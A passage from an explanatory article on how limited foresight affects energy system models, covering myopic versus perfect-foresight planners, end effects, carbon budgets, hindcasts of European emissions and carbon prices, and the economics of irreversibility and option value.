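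Neither number measures the effect of foresight alone. The 13% is the value of the technology to a planner who can prepare for it. The 61% is the cost of a failed strategy, and the strategies also differ in what the planner may build. According to the study's supplement, the early-deployment strategy lets the planner add up to 0.875 GW a year of power plants with existing carbon capture technology. The alternatives allow none, and one of them also halves the maximum building rate for nuclear power, so a country that waits in this way has ruled out some of its options as well as misjudged the future.

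The supplement has a cleaner comparison, in which electricity demand rises by 95% between 2015 and 2050 and both planners follow the early-deployment strategy. The short-sighted planner's plan costs 9% more. The solver was allowed to stop at any plan within 3% of the best possible cost, so the 9% gap is probably real, but a 2% gap could result from that tolerance alone.

### Setting targets or making investments

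The Indonesian study represents short-sightedness through its emissions targets. With perfect foresight, the model has one limit on total emissions for the whole century and finds the cheapest way to spread them over time. In the short-sighted runs, Yuwono and colleagues fix the emissions for each 20-year step in advance, and the model minimises the cost of one step at a time. They tested four levels of ambition, from net zero emissions around 2050 to no net zero before 2100.

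Short-sightedness raised the additional cost of climate policy by only 2.7–4.4% at three of the four levels, but by 32% at the other, which has net zero around 2080. The preset targets at that level are lenient at first and then fall steeply. In 2060, emissions are more than twice as high as in the perfect-foresight plan. By 2100, the planner needs 10 GW of power plants that burn biomass and store the CO₂, while the perfect-foresight plan needs none.

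The 32% is a share of the additional cost, which is a small part of the total. The gap is about $1.3 billion a year, or 2.4% of the power system's annual cost of about $55 billion. The 2.4% is the figure comparable to the 9% from British electricity.

The two national studies also measure different costs. In the British runs, every planner has the same emissions path, so the extra cost comes from poor investment. In the Indonesian runs, only the planner with perfect foresight can choose when to emit, so the cost gap includes the cost of badly timed targets. Yuwono and colleagues think the timing explains the results, because the gap was largest where the two emissions paths were furthest apart. A government that sets a gradual path may therefore lose little by being short-sighted about the targets, but it could still lose a lot if investors put off building.

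### Why do some studies find almost no difference?

The Munich study found that planners with different foresight built very similar energy systems in different ways, at similar total cost. One of its three methods designs a new system from scratch every year. If costs barely changed even with that method, existing plants probably did little to restrict later choices in that model, so planners had little need for foresight.

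Dolderer, Kost and colleagues (2021) found in a model of local energy systems that limited foresight gave fairly similar results to perfect foresight as long as the input data developed steadily. Sudden changes made more of a difference, because only a planner with perfect foresight could prepare for them. Most comparisons in this section contain no sudden changes, so they show what a planner loses by ignoring a predictable future, which may be much less than it would lose to a surprise.

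Stricter climate policy can either increase or reduce the effect of limited foresight. In *Which model features matter?*, Siala, Mier and colleagues (2020) compared five models of the European power market using the same data. With high carbon prices, foresight made little difference. When the price reached only €44 a tonne in 2050, short-sighted models produced considerably different results from those with perfect foresight. A high price probably makes clean power the best choice from the start, so a planner who sees only the present makes the same investments as one with perfect foresight. In the British study, by contrast, the cheapest way to meet the early targets left the system poorly prepared for the later ones.

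Short-sighted planners sometimes build earlier than planners with perfect foresight. In the high-demand case of Heuberger and colleagues, the short-sighted planner spends more on new capacity until 2025, mainly on ordinary gas plants and storage. Siala and colleagues found that models with perfect foresight tend to use the best wind and solar sites later, so that more efficient equipment can be installed there.

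A planner who knows that solar panels will be cheaper in ten years has a reason to wait for them. But panels get cheaper partly because people buy them, so if every country waited, the price might not fall. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues call this kind of waiting "opportunistic investment behaviour", and only 14 of the 308 studies they reviewed included the link between building a technology and its cost. In the others, some of the advantage of perfect foresight may come from waiting for price cuts that happen in the model even if nobody buys early.

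### Not knowing the weather

Many short-sighted models still assume perfect foresight about daily operation. Poncelet and colleagues represent each year by eight typical days and Heuberger and colleagues by eleven, and both models are solved with full knowledge of demand, wind and sunshine on those days. The comparisons therefore leave out the cost of running a power system without knowing next month's weather.

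Schmidt measures the effect of limited weather foresight separately. When the operator sees only one month of weather at a time, the best solar capacity rises by 30 GW (25%) in the United Kingdom, 48 GW (13%) in Germany and 15 GW (7%) in Spain. British onshore wind capacity falls by 20%. The effect is largest in the United Kingdom because its system depends most on wind, which is harder to predict than sunshine.

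Weather forecasts are currently reliable for only about ten days, so assuming a month of foresight is generous, and the real effect could be larger. On the other hand, Schmidt models each country without electricity trade. The differences also mostly disappear if the country can buy unlimited hydrogen from abroad in an emergency. As with building speed, foresight matters less when the planner can fix mistakes quickly.

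### End effects

As the final year approaches, models tend to select plants that are cheap to build but expensive to run. Such distortions are called end effects. They occur once in a perfect-foresight run, near the end, but at the end of every window in a rolling-horizon run. Unless modellers correct for them, they can make the two runs differ for reasons that have little to do with foresight.

In the gas and wind example from the first section, the gas plant costs 4 billion, the wind farm costs 10 billion, and both last twenty years. Suppose now that fuel costs a steady 3.5 billion a decade. Over twenty years, gas costs 11 billion and wind 10 billion, so wind is cheaper. A planner who looks only ten years ahead, but must count the full building cost, compares 7.5 billion for gas with 10 billion for wind and chooses gas. Fuel costs the same in both decades, so a better forecast would not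 have changed this choice.

One remedy is to subtract the value that a plant still has when the window closes, as Coppitters and colleagues do. In the formula that Poncelet and colleagues use for this *salvage value*, a plant with building cost $I$, a lifetime of $L$ years and $R$ years remaining earns a credit of

$$S = I \times \frac{(1+d)^R - 1}{(1+d)^L - 1}$$

where $d$ is the discount rate and $S$ is the credit's value at the time of building. With a rate of 5%, the wind farm earns a credit of 3.8 billion after ten years, which leaves a cost of 6.2 billion. Without discounting, the credit is exactly half the building cost. The planner then compares 5.5 billion for gas with 5 billion for wind and makes the right choice.

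The other common remedy is to count building costs as yearly payments, as in MacroEnergy's myopic runs. Each payment, or *annuity*, is

$$A = I \times \frac{d}{1-(1+d)^{-L}}$$

The planner counts only the payments that fall within the window. For the wind farm, each payment is about 0.8 billion, and ten payments are worth 6.2 billion at the time of building, which matches the figure obtained with the salvage value. The two figures differ if the modeller charges investors an interest rate higher than the discount rate. Mier and Azarova (2021) found that the treatment of investment costs, including these rates, affected a power market model's results more than the model's complexity did.

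The British electricity model uses neither remedy. Heuberger and colleagues charge the full cost of a plant when it is built, and the short-sighted planner decides in five-year steps, so some of the 9% gap is probably an end effect. End effects also appear in the perfect-foresight runs. In one of them, battery capacity falls from 7.9 GW in 2040 to 2.9 GW in 2050, partly because the planner has no reason to build for the years after 2050. Heuberger and colleagues acknowledge these effects but treat them as outside the study's scope.

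Salvage values and annuities set too easy a test for new plants when conditions are getting worse. Both spread a plant's cost evenly over its life, so the planner checks only whether the plant covers the share of its cost that falls within the window. In the Belgian-style model, the carbon price rises from €10 a tonne in 2020 to €40 in 2030 and then by €20 a decade. The planner with a ten-year window replaces old nuclear plants mainly with coal, because the coal plants can cover their costs during the window and the credit offsets the rest. The planner with perfect foresight chooses gas.

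A real investor who saw the carbon price quadruple in ten years would be unlikely to assume that the next thirty years would be just as good for coal. Poncelet and colleagues conclude that this kind of model does not describe investors realistically, because it ignores trends even when they are visible inside the window. They offer the 35% increase in emissions as an illustration of the problem, not an estimate for Belgium.

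The most reliable remedy for end effects is to run the model beyond the period of interest and discard the extra years. Poncelet and colleagues run their perfect-foresight model to 2075 but show results only up to 2050. Overlapping windows do something similar. In Keppo and Strubegger's model, each ten years of decisions become final only after being optimized together with the following twenty years. Operations researchers use the term *decision horizon* for the foresight needed to protect the first decision from end effects. It can be very long for assets that last half a century. A higher discount rate shortens it by giving later years less weight, but this also tends to delay clean investments and give less priority to the interests of future generations.

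Of the 181 studies that Ruiz Manuel and colleagues could examine in detail, only 15 reported running the model beyond the year they were interested in. Many stop at 2050 because governments have promised to reach their targets by then.

### What happens to a budget for the whole period?

Emissions budgets cause a different problem. A model that plans in ten-year windows can use up a forty-year budget early, because it doesn't account for the years beyond each window. Fuso Nerini and colleagues encountered this when they converted their British model. A budget for 2010 to 2050 would run out by about 2025, after the first few windows, and the later windows would have no solution. Limits on a technology's total capacity caused a similar problem.

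They therefore replaced some of these limits with limits that change steadily over time and divided others among the windows. This makes the model solvable but, as mentioned in the previous section, it also gives a short-sighted planner help from someone with a longer view. The three-period example from that section shows how. Demand is 10 in each period, clean capacity starts at 2 and can at most double each period, and total emissions may not exceed 12. Suppose that clean energy costs more than fossil fuel, so a short-sighted planner builds only what the current limit requires:

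| Emissions allowed | Clean capacity built | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 in total | 2, then 4 | Budget exceeded in period two |
| 8, 4 and 0 | 2, then 4 | Limit exceeded in period two |
| 7, 4 and 1 | 3, 6 and 9 | All limits met |

The planner has the same limited foresight in all three cases. It succeeds with the third set of limits because whoever chose them knew how fast clean capacity could grow and what future demand would be, and made the planner start early enough. If demand rose to 12 in period two, the same limits would fail, since a capacity of 6 would leave emissions of 6 instead of the permitted 4.

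The British path follows the advice of the Committee on Climate Change, which uses perfect-foresight models among other tools. Yuwono and colleagues averaged 416 possible emissions paths for Indonesia, derived from global climate scenarios that run to 2100. The short-sighted planners in these studies are therefore more like a company that obeys a far-sighted regulator than a country where nobody looks ahead. The measured cost of short-sightedness is probably too low for such a country.

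To keep the comparison fair, Fuso Nerini and colleagues imposed the changed limits on the perfect-foresight run as well. This prevented the run from optimizing the timing of emissions, which may have raised its costs and narrowed the gap further. Yuwono and colleagues kept the timing flexible, so their gap combines the value of good timing with the value of good investment. Mannhardt and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving most of the budget undivided and charging a penalty for exceeding it.

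Fuso Nerini and colleagues also replaced the emissions limits with the carbon prices from their perfect-foresight run, which rise from £37 a tonne in 2020 to £288 in 2050. A planner with perfect foresight would build the same system under these prices as under the limits. Emissions fell by only about 70% with 20-year windows and 67% with 10-year windows, instead of 80%. A price of £37 is enough to start an expensive switch to new vehicles only if the investor knows it will rise to £288. To reach the target with 10-year windows, the 2050 price would have to exceed £1,000.

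The European prices described in the previous section worked better, keeping the overshoot under 10% when they were set to account for slow construction. But that figure is for total emissions over three decades, while the British one is for emissions in the final year, when early neglect has the most effect. *Evaluation of sector-coupled energy systems using different foresight horizons*, a second study from Munich, found that carbon budgets were better than carbon prices at keeping a model of Germany close to the cheapest transition.

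## Do real decision-makers plan with short foresight?

Real decision-makers often act as if they look only a few years ahead, but there is little good evidence that short foresight is the reason. In the European carbon market, companies seem to have gone from short-sighted to far-sighted within about four years.

Modellers often defend short-sighted runs as realistic. According to *A modeler's guide to handle complexity in energy systems optimization* (2020), myopic models better capture the short-sighted decisions people make under real economic conditions. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) argues that perfect foresight is unsuitable for describing behaviour, because nobody has information about the whole period in advance. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues are more cautious and think that whether leaving out anticipation is realistic depends on the research question.

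This defence mixes two claims. The first, that planners do not know about future shocks, is true. Nobody in 2019 knew how high gas prices would be in 2022. A staged test can reflect this just by hiding such events from the planner. The second claim is that planners ignore things they could foresee, such as a law that takes effect in fifteen years. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer determines how long the window in a limited-foresight run should be.

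### Europe's emissions from 2016 to 2021

Modellers can study this question by *hindcasting*, or running a model over past years and comparing the result with what happened. If a run with short foresight matches the record better than an otherwise identical run with perfect foresight, that is evidence that decision-makers planned with short foresight.

Mannhardt and colleagues compared actual emissions from European electricity and heating with emissions under two modelled planners. From 2016 to 2021, these sectors emitted 9.5 billion tonnes of CO₂. Under the planner with perfect foresight, they would have emitted 6.8 billion tonnes, 28% less. Under the planner with four-year foresight, they would have emitted 10.5 billion tonnes, 11% more than they actually did. Mannhardt and colleagues conclude that decision-making in the European energy transition has been short-sighted.

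However, the two runs also differ in that only the short-sighted planner has a limit on how fast it can build. In the projections from 2022, the planner with perfect foresight adds more than 500 GW of generating capacity in the first year. Europe's failure to add anything close to that much in 2016 is weak evidence of how far ahead anyone was planning.

The article reports hindcasts for only two of the four combinations of foresight and building speed. The most useful missing one is perfect foresight with slow building. In the projections, slow building raises the early emissions of a planner with perfect foresight, so emissions in this hindcast would probably have exceeded 6.8 billion tonnes. If they came close to 9.5 billion, the hindcasts would provide little evidence that real decision-makers plan with short foresight. However, both short-sighted planners in the projections start with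 emissions close to the historical rate, even the one that can build without limit. This suggests that foresight matters in the model, but it doesn't show how much of the 2016–2021 gap foresight explains.

The hindcast also assumes that Europe was trying to stay within a carbon budget. Mannhardt and colleagues calculated this budget themselves by dividing a global one equally per person. The European Union agreed on its climate law, which sets a goal of climate neutrality by 2050, only in April 2021. A government with perfect foresight that had not accepted the budget would also have emitted more than 6.8 billion tonnes.

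The choice of four years is based on the length of electoral cycles, not on investment data. Mannhardt and colleagues acknowledge that real investors look further ahead than the people who run power plants from day to day, and that nobody knows how far ahead real short-sighted planners look.

### Carbon prices before and after the reforms

Prices can be better evidence of foresight than emissions are. In the European Union's emissions trading system, power companies and factories need an allowance for each tonne of CO₂ they emit, and they can save unused allowances for later years. A company that expects allowances to become scarce has a reason to buy them early, which raises the price today. If it expects a price of €200 in 2040 and discounts future money at 5% a year, it should be willing to pay up to €75 in 2020. A company that looks only ten years ahead and expects plenty of allowances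 throughout would pay much less.

Sitarz, Pahle and colleagues (2024), in *EU carbon prices signal high policy credibility and farsighted actors*, used this link to test how far ahead companies were looking. The researchers, most of them at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, ran a model of European electricity and industry with perfect foresight and with ten-year windows that move forward every five years. They then compared the modelled carbon prices with the real ones:

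| Period | Real price per tonne | Better match |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | Under €10 | Ten-year foresight |
| 2019–2020 | €20–30 | Perfect foresight, with the rules adopted in 2018 |
| 2021–2022 | €70–90 | Perfect foresight, with the stricter rules proposed in 2021 |

The 2018 reform made the emissions cap fall faster, by 2.2% of its 2005 level each year instead of 1.74%. It also strengthened a reserve that takes surplus allowances off the market. In the model, these changes affect short-sighted companies too little to explain the price rise. Allowances were still plentiful, so a higher price makes more sense if companies were anticipating scarcity many years ahead.

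End effects are unlikely to explain the difference between the two runs, because the short-sighted version includes salvage values. When the researchers switched off the carbon market and held technology prices constant, both versions gave identical results.

Financial speculation is another possible explanation for the price rise. Outside investors hold an estimated 5–10% of allowance futures. In the model, investors who buy 5% of the auctioned allowances raise the 2025 price by less than €10 if everyone else remains short-sighted.

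The match with ten-year foresight before 2018 is weaker evidence than it looks, since Sitarz and colleagues chose ten years partly because earlier studies had found that this window best reproduced the carbon market. It was also the shortest overlapping window their model could handle. The later match is better evidence, but gas prices also rose sharply in 2021 and 2022. Expensive gas makes coal power more attractive, which increases demand for allowances, and a model with five-year steps cannot easily separate this effect from a change in foresight.

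Sitarz and colleagues think companies started looking further ahead because the reforms convinced them that the European Union would keep its promises. The model does not measure trust, so this is a hypothesis. If it is right, these companies may never have been short-sighted in the ordinary sense. If the company that expects a price of €200 in 2040 thinks the cap has only a 10% chance of surviving until then, and allowances would otherwise be worthless, it should pay no more than €7.50 in 2020. That is a typical price from before the reforms, even though the company is looking twenty years ahead.

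In either case, behaviour can change quickly, whereas most limited-foresight models keep the same foresight window for decades. It could also change back. In 2022, Poland proposed freezing the carbon price at €30 or suspending the market, and the European Union refused. Sitarz and colleagues modelled a crisis that destroys trust in 2025 and makes companies short-sighted again. In their scenario, the carbon price falls below €30, and over the next ten years companies build onshore wind at about a third of the rate they would with perfect foresight.

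### Running power plants during the 2022 energy crisis

*Can Optimal Dispatch Models Recreate Reality?* (2026) tests a different kind of foresight by reconstructing Europe's energy crisis. The planner cannot build anything and decides only how to run existing power plants in 35 countries, hour by hour, from 2020 to 2024. The researchers compare the modelled electricity prices with real ones and divide each error by the average of the two prices. For example, a modelled price of 150 and a real price of 100 give an error of 50/125, or 40%.

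| Planner's foresight | Fuel and CO₂ prices | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole year | Fixed | 53.5% |
| Whole year | Historical | 21.3% |
| Two weeks | Historical | 20.8% |

Using historical fuel prices reduces the error by 32 percentage points, and shortening the planner's foresight reduces it by only half a point more. Even that half point is doubtful. In the two-week runs, Norway sometimes had to cut off up to 25% of its electricity demand, which did not happen in reality, and the researchers removed the resulting extreme prices before calculating the error.

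Norway gets most of its electricity from hydropower, and its reservoirs store water from one season to the next. The model couldn't represent this seasonal storage because it required every reservoir to end each two-week window as full as it had started. Without that rule, the planner might have emptied the reservoirs, since leftover water would have no value within the window. Real operators value water they may need months later, so in this case two-week foresight is clearly too short. The researchers suggest replacing the rule with a price on stored water.

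Some other errors had nothing to do with foresight. The model produced a price of about €600 per megawatt-hour for Spain in August 2022. The real price was much lower because in June Spain and Portugal had capped the price of gas used to generate electricity. A modeller who looked only at the size of the error might have blamed it on the planner's foresight.

### Britain's "dash for gas"

Trutnevyte (2016), in *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?*, modelled the British electricity system from 1990 to 2014 with perfect foresight, using historical costs and demand where available. The real system cost 16% more than the cheapest plan at a discount rate of 3.5%, and 12% more at 8%. When she varied the uncertain inputs, the excess ranged from 9% to 23%.

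Some of this looks like the result of limited foresight. In the early 1990s, British companies rapidly built gas-fired power plants in the "dash for gas". The model calculates its plan using later gas prices and demand. It builds fewer of these plants because gas prices rise after 2000, and it adds less capacity before the 2008 financial crisis because demand falls afterward. By 2004, the real system had cost only about 5% more than the cheapest plan, and most of the excess came later.

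But the companies had other reasons to choose gas. The government had just privatised the industry and wanted new firms to compete with the established generators. The regulator let regional electricity companies pass on to their customers the cost of buying power from new gas plants, despite evidence that these plants could be more expensive than the ones they replaced. Debts and uncertain public support held back nuclear power, and pollution rules discouraged new coal plants. After 2005, climate policy led to more renewable power, which the model avoids because it has no climate policy and renewables cost more.

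So Britain paid some of the extra cost to achieve other goals. People may be willing to do this. Trutnevyte cites interviews in Switzerland in which various stakeholders said they would accept 30% higher costs for aims such as environmental protection or energy independence.

We also can't reliably infer planners' foresight from the mix of power plants. Trutnevyte generated 500 alternative histories of Britain's power system that cost at most 23% more than the cheapest. Among them, the capacity of individual technologies, such as coal, gas and nuclear power, varied by 10–40 GW. Small differences in cost or policy could therefore have led to a very different system, even with the same foresight. Trutnevyte did not run a short-sighted version of the model, so we can't tell from the study whether one would have come closer to what Britain built.

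### Changing plans without new information

A planner can also see the whole future and still act short-sightedly. Koutsandreas and Keppo (2026), in *How can energy system models align with the real-world tragedy of the horizon?*, model *time-inconsistent* planners, who change their plans because they value the same future year differently as it gets closer. Most models use a constant discount rate. In this one, the rate is higher for years further from the planner's present, so the rate for any given year falls as that year approaches.

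Suppose the discount rate is 5% for costs and savings ten years away and 10% for those twenty years away. A wind farm would cost 100 in 2030 and save 200 in 2040. In 2020, the planner values the cost at 61 and the saving at 30, so it plans not to build. In 2030, the cost is 100 and the saving is worth 123, so it builds after all, even though it has learned nothing new. With a constant rate of 5%, the planner would have chosen the wind farm in both years.

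Ordinary limited foresight is an extreme version of this. Koutsandreas and Keppo point out that ignoring everything beyond a window is the same as applying an infinite discount rate to those years. When the window moves forward, the rate for the newly visible years drops to its normal level.

They tested two curves on the Greek power sector, with a planner that revises its plans every year from 2019 to 2050. On the *logarithmic* curve, the discount rate rises steeply at first, and costs more than about 15 years away count for almost nothing. On the *exponential* curve, it rises slowly at first, and this point comes after about 30 years. The planner faces either a carbon price or a fixed carbon budget, both taken from a run with a constant rate of 5%. The table compares the results with that run:

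| Policy | Exponential curve | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price | Early plans rely on gas, but the planner later switches to wind and ends up close to the constant-rate path | Gas remains important in 2050, wind grows too late, and costs stay much higher |
| Carbon budget | The timing of emission cuts changes slightly | The timing changes more, but costs still end up fairly close to the constant-rate run |

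With the carbon price and the exponential curve, the early plans include up to ten times as much gas power in 2050 as the country finally uses, though later revisions correct most of the mistake. With the logarithmic curve, the planner puts off wind for so long that the wind industry cannot grow fast enough once the planner decides to build more. The budget prevents this because the planner cannot exceed it, however little weight it gives the distant future. Koutsandreas and Keppo note that real governments can abandon their predecessors' commitments.

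Koutsandreas and Keppo checked whether yearly revisions were realistic, since real projects take years to prepare. They looked at how plans changed in the last five years before several target dates. The planner mostly added solar and wind power, which are fairly quick to build, and rarely cancelled anything.

The researchers chose the two curves for illustration and do not claim that either describes real planners. The planner in the Greek model turns out more patient than it had planned to be. Behavioural economists usually describe the opposite pattern, in which people plan to be patient later and then give in when the time comes, like someone who always intends to start saving next year. A government that behaved this way might keep promising wind farms and putting them off, in which case regular revision would help less than it does in this study.

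### Weak policy, other goals and many actors

The same behaviour can therefore have several causes. Companies may not look far ahead, or they may do so but not believe that a climate policy will last. They may also rely on forecasts that turn out to be wrong, or pursue a goal that the model leaves out.

The number of decision-makers matters too. Suppose ten power companies share an emissions budget that no law divides among them, and all ten know exactly when it will run out. A company that cuts its emissions by a tonne pays the full cost, but the other nine can emit that tonne instead. Each company therefore has little reason to cut, and together they may exhaust the budget as quickly as a single short-sighted planner would. Mannhardt and colleagues use one planner for 28 countries and acknowledge that this leaves out the variety of real actors.

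Agent-based models represent these actors separately. *Long-term electricity market agent based model validation using genetic algorithm based optimization* (2020) uses one called ElecSim, in which generating companies make their own investments with incomplete information. Mannhardt and colleagues object that it is often unclear how such models generate decisions. Effects are easier to trace to their causes in a model with a single cost-minimising planner, even if that planner is less realistic.

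Of these studies, the one on carbon prices comes closest to separating the explanations, because the reforms changed the distant future more than the present and the price responded. But it cannot distinguish a company that ignores 2040 from one that doubts the law will still be in force then. The difference matters for policy because better long-term forecasts might help the first company, while the second would need a law that is harder to repeal.

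## When is it better to wait, and when to act early?

Waiting is usually better when useful information will arrive soon and an early commitment would be hard to undo. Acting early is better when delay does lasting damage, or when the only way to learn is to try. In the Belgian study, holding back on solar panels made the goal unreachable in some scenarios, so keeping options open can require doing more.

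### The irreversibility effect

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area whose future value is uncertain. A planner who leaves the area wild can still develop it later, but cannot undo development. If people will later know more about the area's value, developing it now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. A planner who expects to learn more should therefore be more reluctant to develop than one who does not. Economists call this the *irreversibility effect*. Henry published a similar argument, also in 1974.

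Suppose that developing a site now yields 8 in each of two periods and is irreversible. Leaving the site alone yields nothing in period one. In period two, the preserved site turns out to be worth either 0 or 30, with equal odds. The owner can instead develop it then, for a yield of 8.

| Choice | Preserved site is worth 0 | Preserved site is worth 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 16 | 16 | 16 |
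| Wait, but learn nothing before period two | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Wait, and learn the value before period two | 8 | 30 | 19 |

An owner who waits but learns nothing will preserve the site in period two, because preserving it is worth 15 on average and developing it is worth only 8. An owner who first learns what the preserved site is worth can develop it if the value is 0 and preserve it if the value is 30. Learning therefore raises the value of waiting from 15 to 19, and this difference of 4 is the *quasi-option value*. Developing now is worth 16, so waiting is better only if the owner will learn the site's value before period two's decision.

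Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If $B_2(1,\theta)$ and $B_2(0,\theta)$ are the period-two benefits of a developed and a preserved site, and $\theta$ is the unknown, then

$$QOV = E\big[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\,B_2(1,\theta)\}\big] - \max\big\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\;E[B_2(1,\theta)]\big\}$$

The quasi-option value cannot be negative, because an owner who learns something can always ignore it. It also does not depend on the owner being averse to risk. It is the value of learning the truth after first deciding to wait, unlike the expected value of perfect information, which is the value of knowing the truth before the first decision.

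Neither planner in the Belgian tests would wait for new information. The planner with perfect foresight already knows what the site is worth. The baseline planner in the staged test does not expect to learn anything new, so it would compare 16 with 15 and develop the site.

### When should a company invest?

Dixit and Pindyck applied the same reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Pindyck had pointed out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) that companies can usually delay an investment but cannot recover most of the money once they have spent it. An opportunity to invest is then like a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Investing uses up the option. Economists therefore call this approach *real options* analysis.

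Their best-known example is a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to either $100 or $300, with equal odds, and stay there. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) gives the value of each choice at an interest rate of 10%:

| Choice | Expected profit in today's money |
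|---|---|
| Build now | $600 |
| Commit today to building next year | $545 |
| Wait a year, then build only if the price rises | $773 |

Under the usual rule, a company invests whenever the expected profit is positive, so it would build now and give up the $173 it could gain by waiting. Delay by itself costs $55, because the lost year of sales outweighs the gain from paying for the factory later. But waiting also lets the company avoid building a factory that would lose money, which is worth about $227.

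Fisher argued that Dixit and Pindyck's option value was the same as the quasi-option value, but Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that this holds only in special cases, and Fisher conceded the point. Traeger explains the difference in *What's the Option?* (2013). The quasi-option value is the gain from learning for someone who has already decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's value is the net gain from being able to wait and learn, compared with a choice between now and never. For the site, the first is 19 − 15 = 4 and the second is 19 − 16 = 3. For the factory, they are $227 and $173. Both lead to the right decision if used correctly, but comparing option values from different studies can be misleading.

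Pindyck also argued that governments that want more investment should make policy stable and credible. A company that expects the rules to change next year has a good reason to delay investing.

### Why the result is not general

The site owner has an all-or-nothing choice, but most planners also decide how much to build. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, worked out when the prospect of better information raises or lowers that amount.

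In his model, the planner chooses $x_1$, receives some news about an unknown $z$, and then chooses $x_2$ from the options that $x_1$ has left open, written $C(x_1)$. Let $\xi$ be the list of probabilities that the planner gives to the possible values of $z$ after hearing the news. The best the planner can then expect is

$$J(x_1,\xi) = \max_{x_2 \in C(x_1)} \sum_i \xi_i\, U(x_1,x_2,z_i)$$

The effect of better information on $x_1$ depends on the slope $\partial J/\partial x_1$, the value of having chosen slightly more $x_1$. If the slope is convex in $\xi$, better information leads to the same or a higher $x_1$. If it is concave, better information leads to the same or a lower $x_1$. If it is neither, better information can raise or lower $x_1$.

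Epstein's example of a planner who can turn farmland into highways but not the reverse illustrates convexity. Suppose one more hectare of farmland in period two would be worth 6 more than a hectare of highway if the news is good for farming and 4 less if it is bad, with equal odds. If the planner must decide before hearing the news, keeping the hectare as farmland is worth 1 more than paving it, on average. If the planner hears the news first, they can keep the hectare when the news is good and pave it when the news is bad, which raises the average gain to 3. Better information therefore makes unpaved land more valuable, so the planner paves less in period one.

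In decisions about saving, however, the prospect of learning can lead people to spend more now, even though they cannot get that money back. A person decides how much to save this year and will learn more about investment returns before deciding again next year. Better information makes savings more useful, which is a reason to save more, but it also makes the person better off later, which is a reason to spend more now. With the standard utility function Epstein uses, the prospect of learning raises savings if relative risk aversion is below 1, lowers them if it is above 1, and has no effect if it is exactly 1.

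Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found a similar condition for a product that may turn out to be harmful. Expected scientific progress justifies using less of it now only if people's prudence is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes people save more. For the utility function in Epstein's savings example, prudence is $(\alpha+1)/c$ and risk aversion is $\alpha/c$, where $c$ is consumption and $\alpha$ is relative risk aversion. The condition becomes $\alpha < 1$, the same threshold as before.

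Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think that exceptions are rarer than this work suggests. They point out that Epstein's condition guarantees the irreversibility effect, but that the effect can also occur without it. They also reinterpret one of Epstein's examples, in which a company orders machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers once it knows more. Better information can make the company order more or fewer machines, depending on how easily workers can replace them. Narain and colleagues argue that in both cases the company moves towards the order that gives it the widest range of possible output, and that flexibility means having this range.

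Their definition makes sense for a company, but under it "keep your options open" no longer means "commit to less", because a company with more machines may have more options. They accept that the savings example is a real exception, but attribute it to people's reluctance to let their spending vary from year to year rather than to risk aversion. Under the simpler test in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect holds if information is worth more to a planner with more flexibility.

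### Climate policy has two irreversibilities

*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes a conflict that the site example leaves out. CO₂ stays in the air for centuries, so a planner who expects to learn more may want to emit less now. But money spent on pollution control is hard to recover, so the same planner may want to spend less on it now in case it proves unnecessary.

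Suppose a country can spend 10 on a clean power plant now, or wait until it knows whether warming will be mild or severe. If warming is severe, the country needs the plant anyway, and the emissions from waiting cause lasting damage of 6. If warming is mild, it does not need the plant.

| Choice | Cost if warming is mild | Cost if warming is severe | Average at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
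| Wait | 0 | 16 | 8 |

The country should wait. If it could sell an unneeded plant for 5, building now would cost 7.5 on average, and it should build. More generally, let $p$ be the probability of severe warming, $D$ the lasting damage from delay, and $S$ the part of the investment that the country cannot recover. Building now is better if

$$p\,D > (1-p)\,S$$

Waiting may also require an investment. If the country needs electricity while it waits and has to spend 4 on a gas plant to supply it, the average cost of waiting rises from 8 to 12, and building the clean plant now is better again. Energy planners often face this choice, because demand for power doesn't stop while they gather information.

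Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem cannot determine whether the prospect of learning should lead to larger or smaller emissions cuts now. The irreversibility of emissions can have little effect, partly because a planner who gets bad news can still cut future emissions. Past emissions constrain the planner only if it then wants to remove more CO₂ than it can. In the working-paper version, Ulph and Ulph also added learning to an existing numerical model. For most of the values they tried, the best policy was to cut emissions less now if better information would arrive later.

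According to *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* (Sims and Finnoff, 2016), sunk investment often has a larger effect than irreversible environmental damage. By contrast, the textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) cites two other studies, in its answer to an exercise on waiting, in which the irreversibility of emissions usually dominates under realistic assumptions. This supports a near-term carbon tax.

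These findings conflict less than they seem to. Ulph and Ulph compare the best policy with learning to the best policy without it. For example, a planner who expects better information might cut emissions by 20% instead of 25%, which is a smaller cut but still far from "wait and see". The possibility of sudden, permanent changes in the climate also strengthens the case for early action, since a planner may not learn where a threshold lies until after crossing it.

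### What tips the balance?

Small changes to the site example can make developing now the better choice. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Develop now | Wait | Developing now is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 16 | 19 | – |
| Only a 20% chance of learning the value in time | 16 | 15.8 | The chance is below 25% |
| The owner can restore a developed site for 10 | 22 | 19 | Restoring it costs less than 16 |
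| Developing yields 12 in period one instead of 8 | 20 | 19 | It yields more than 11 |
| Only development reveals the value | 16 | 15 | – |

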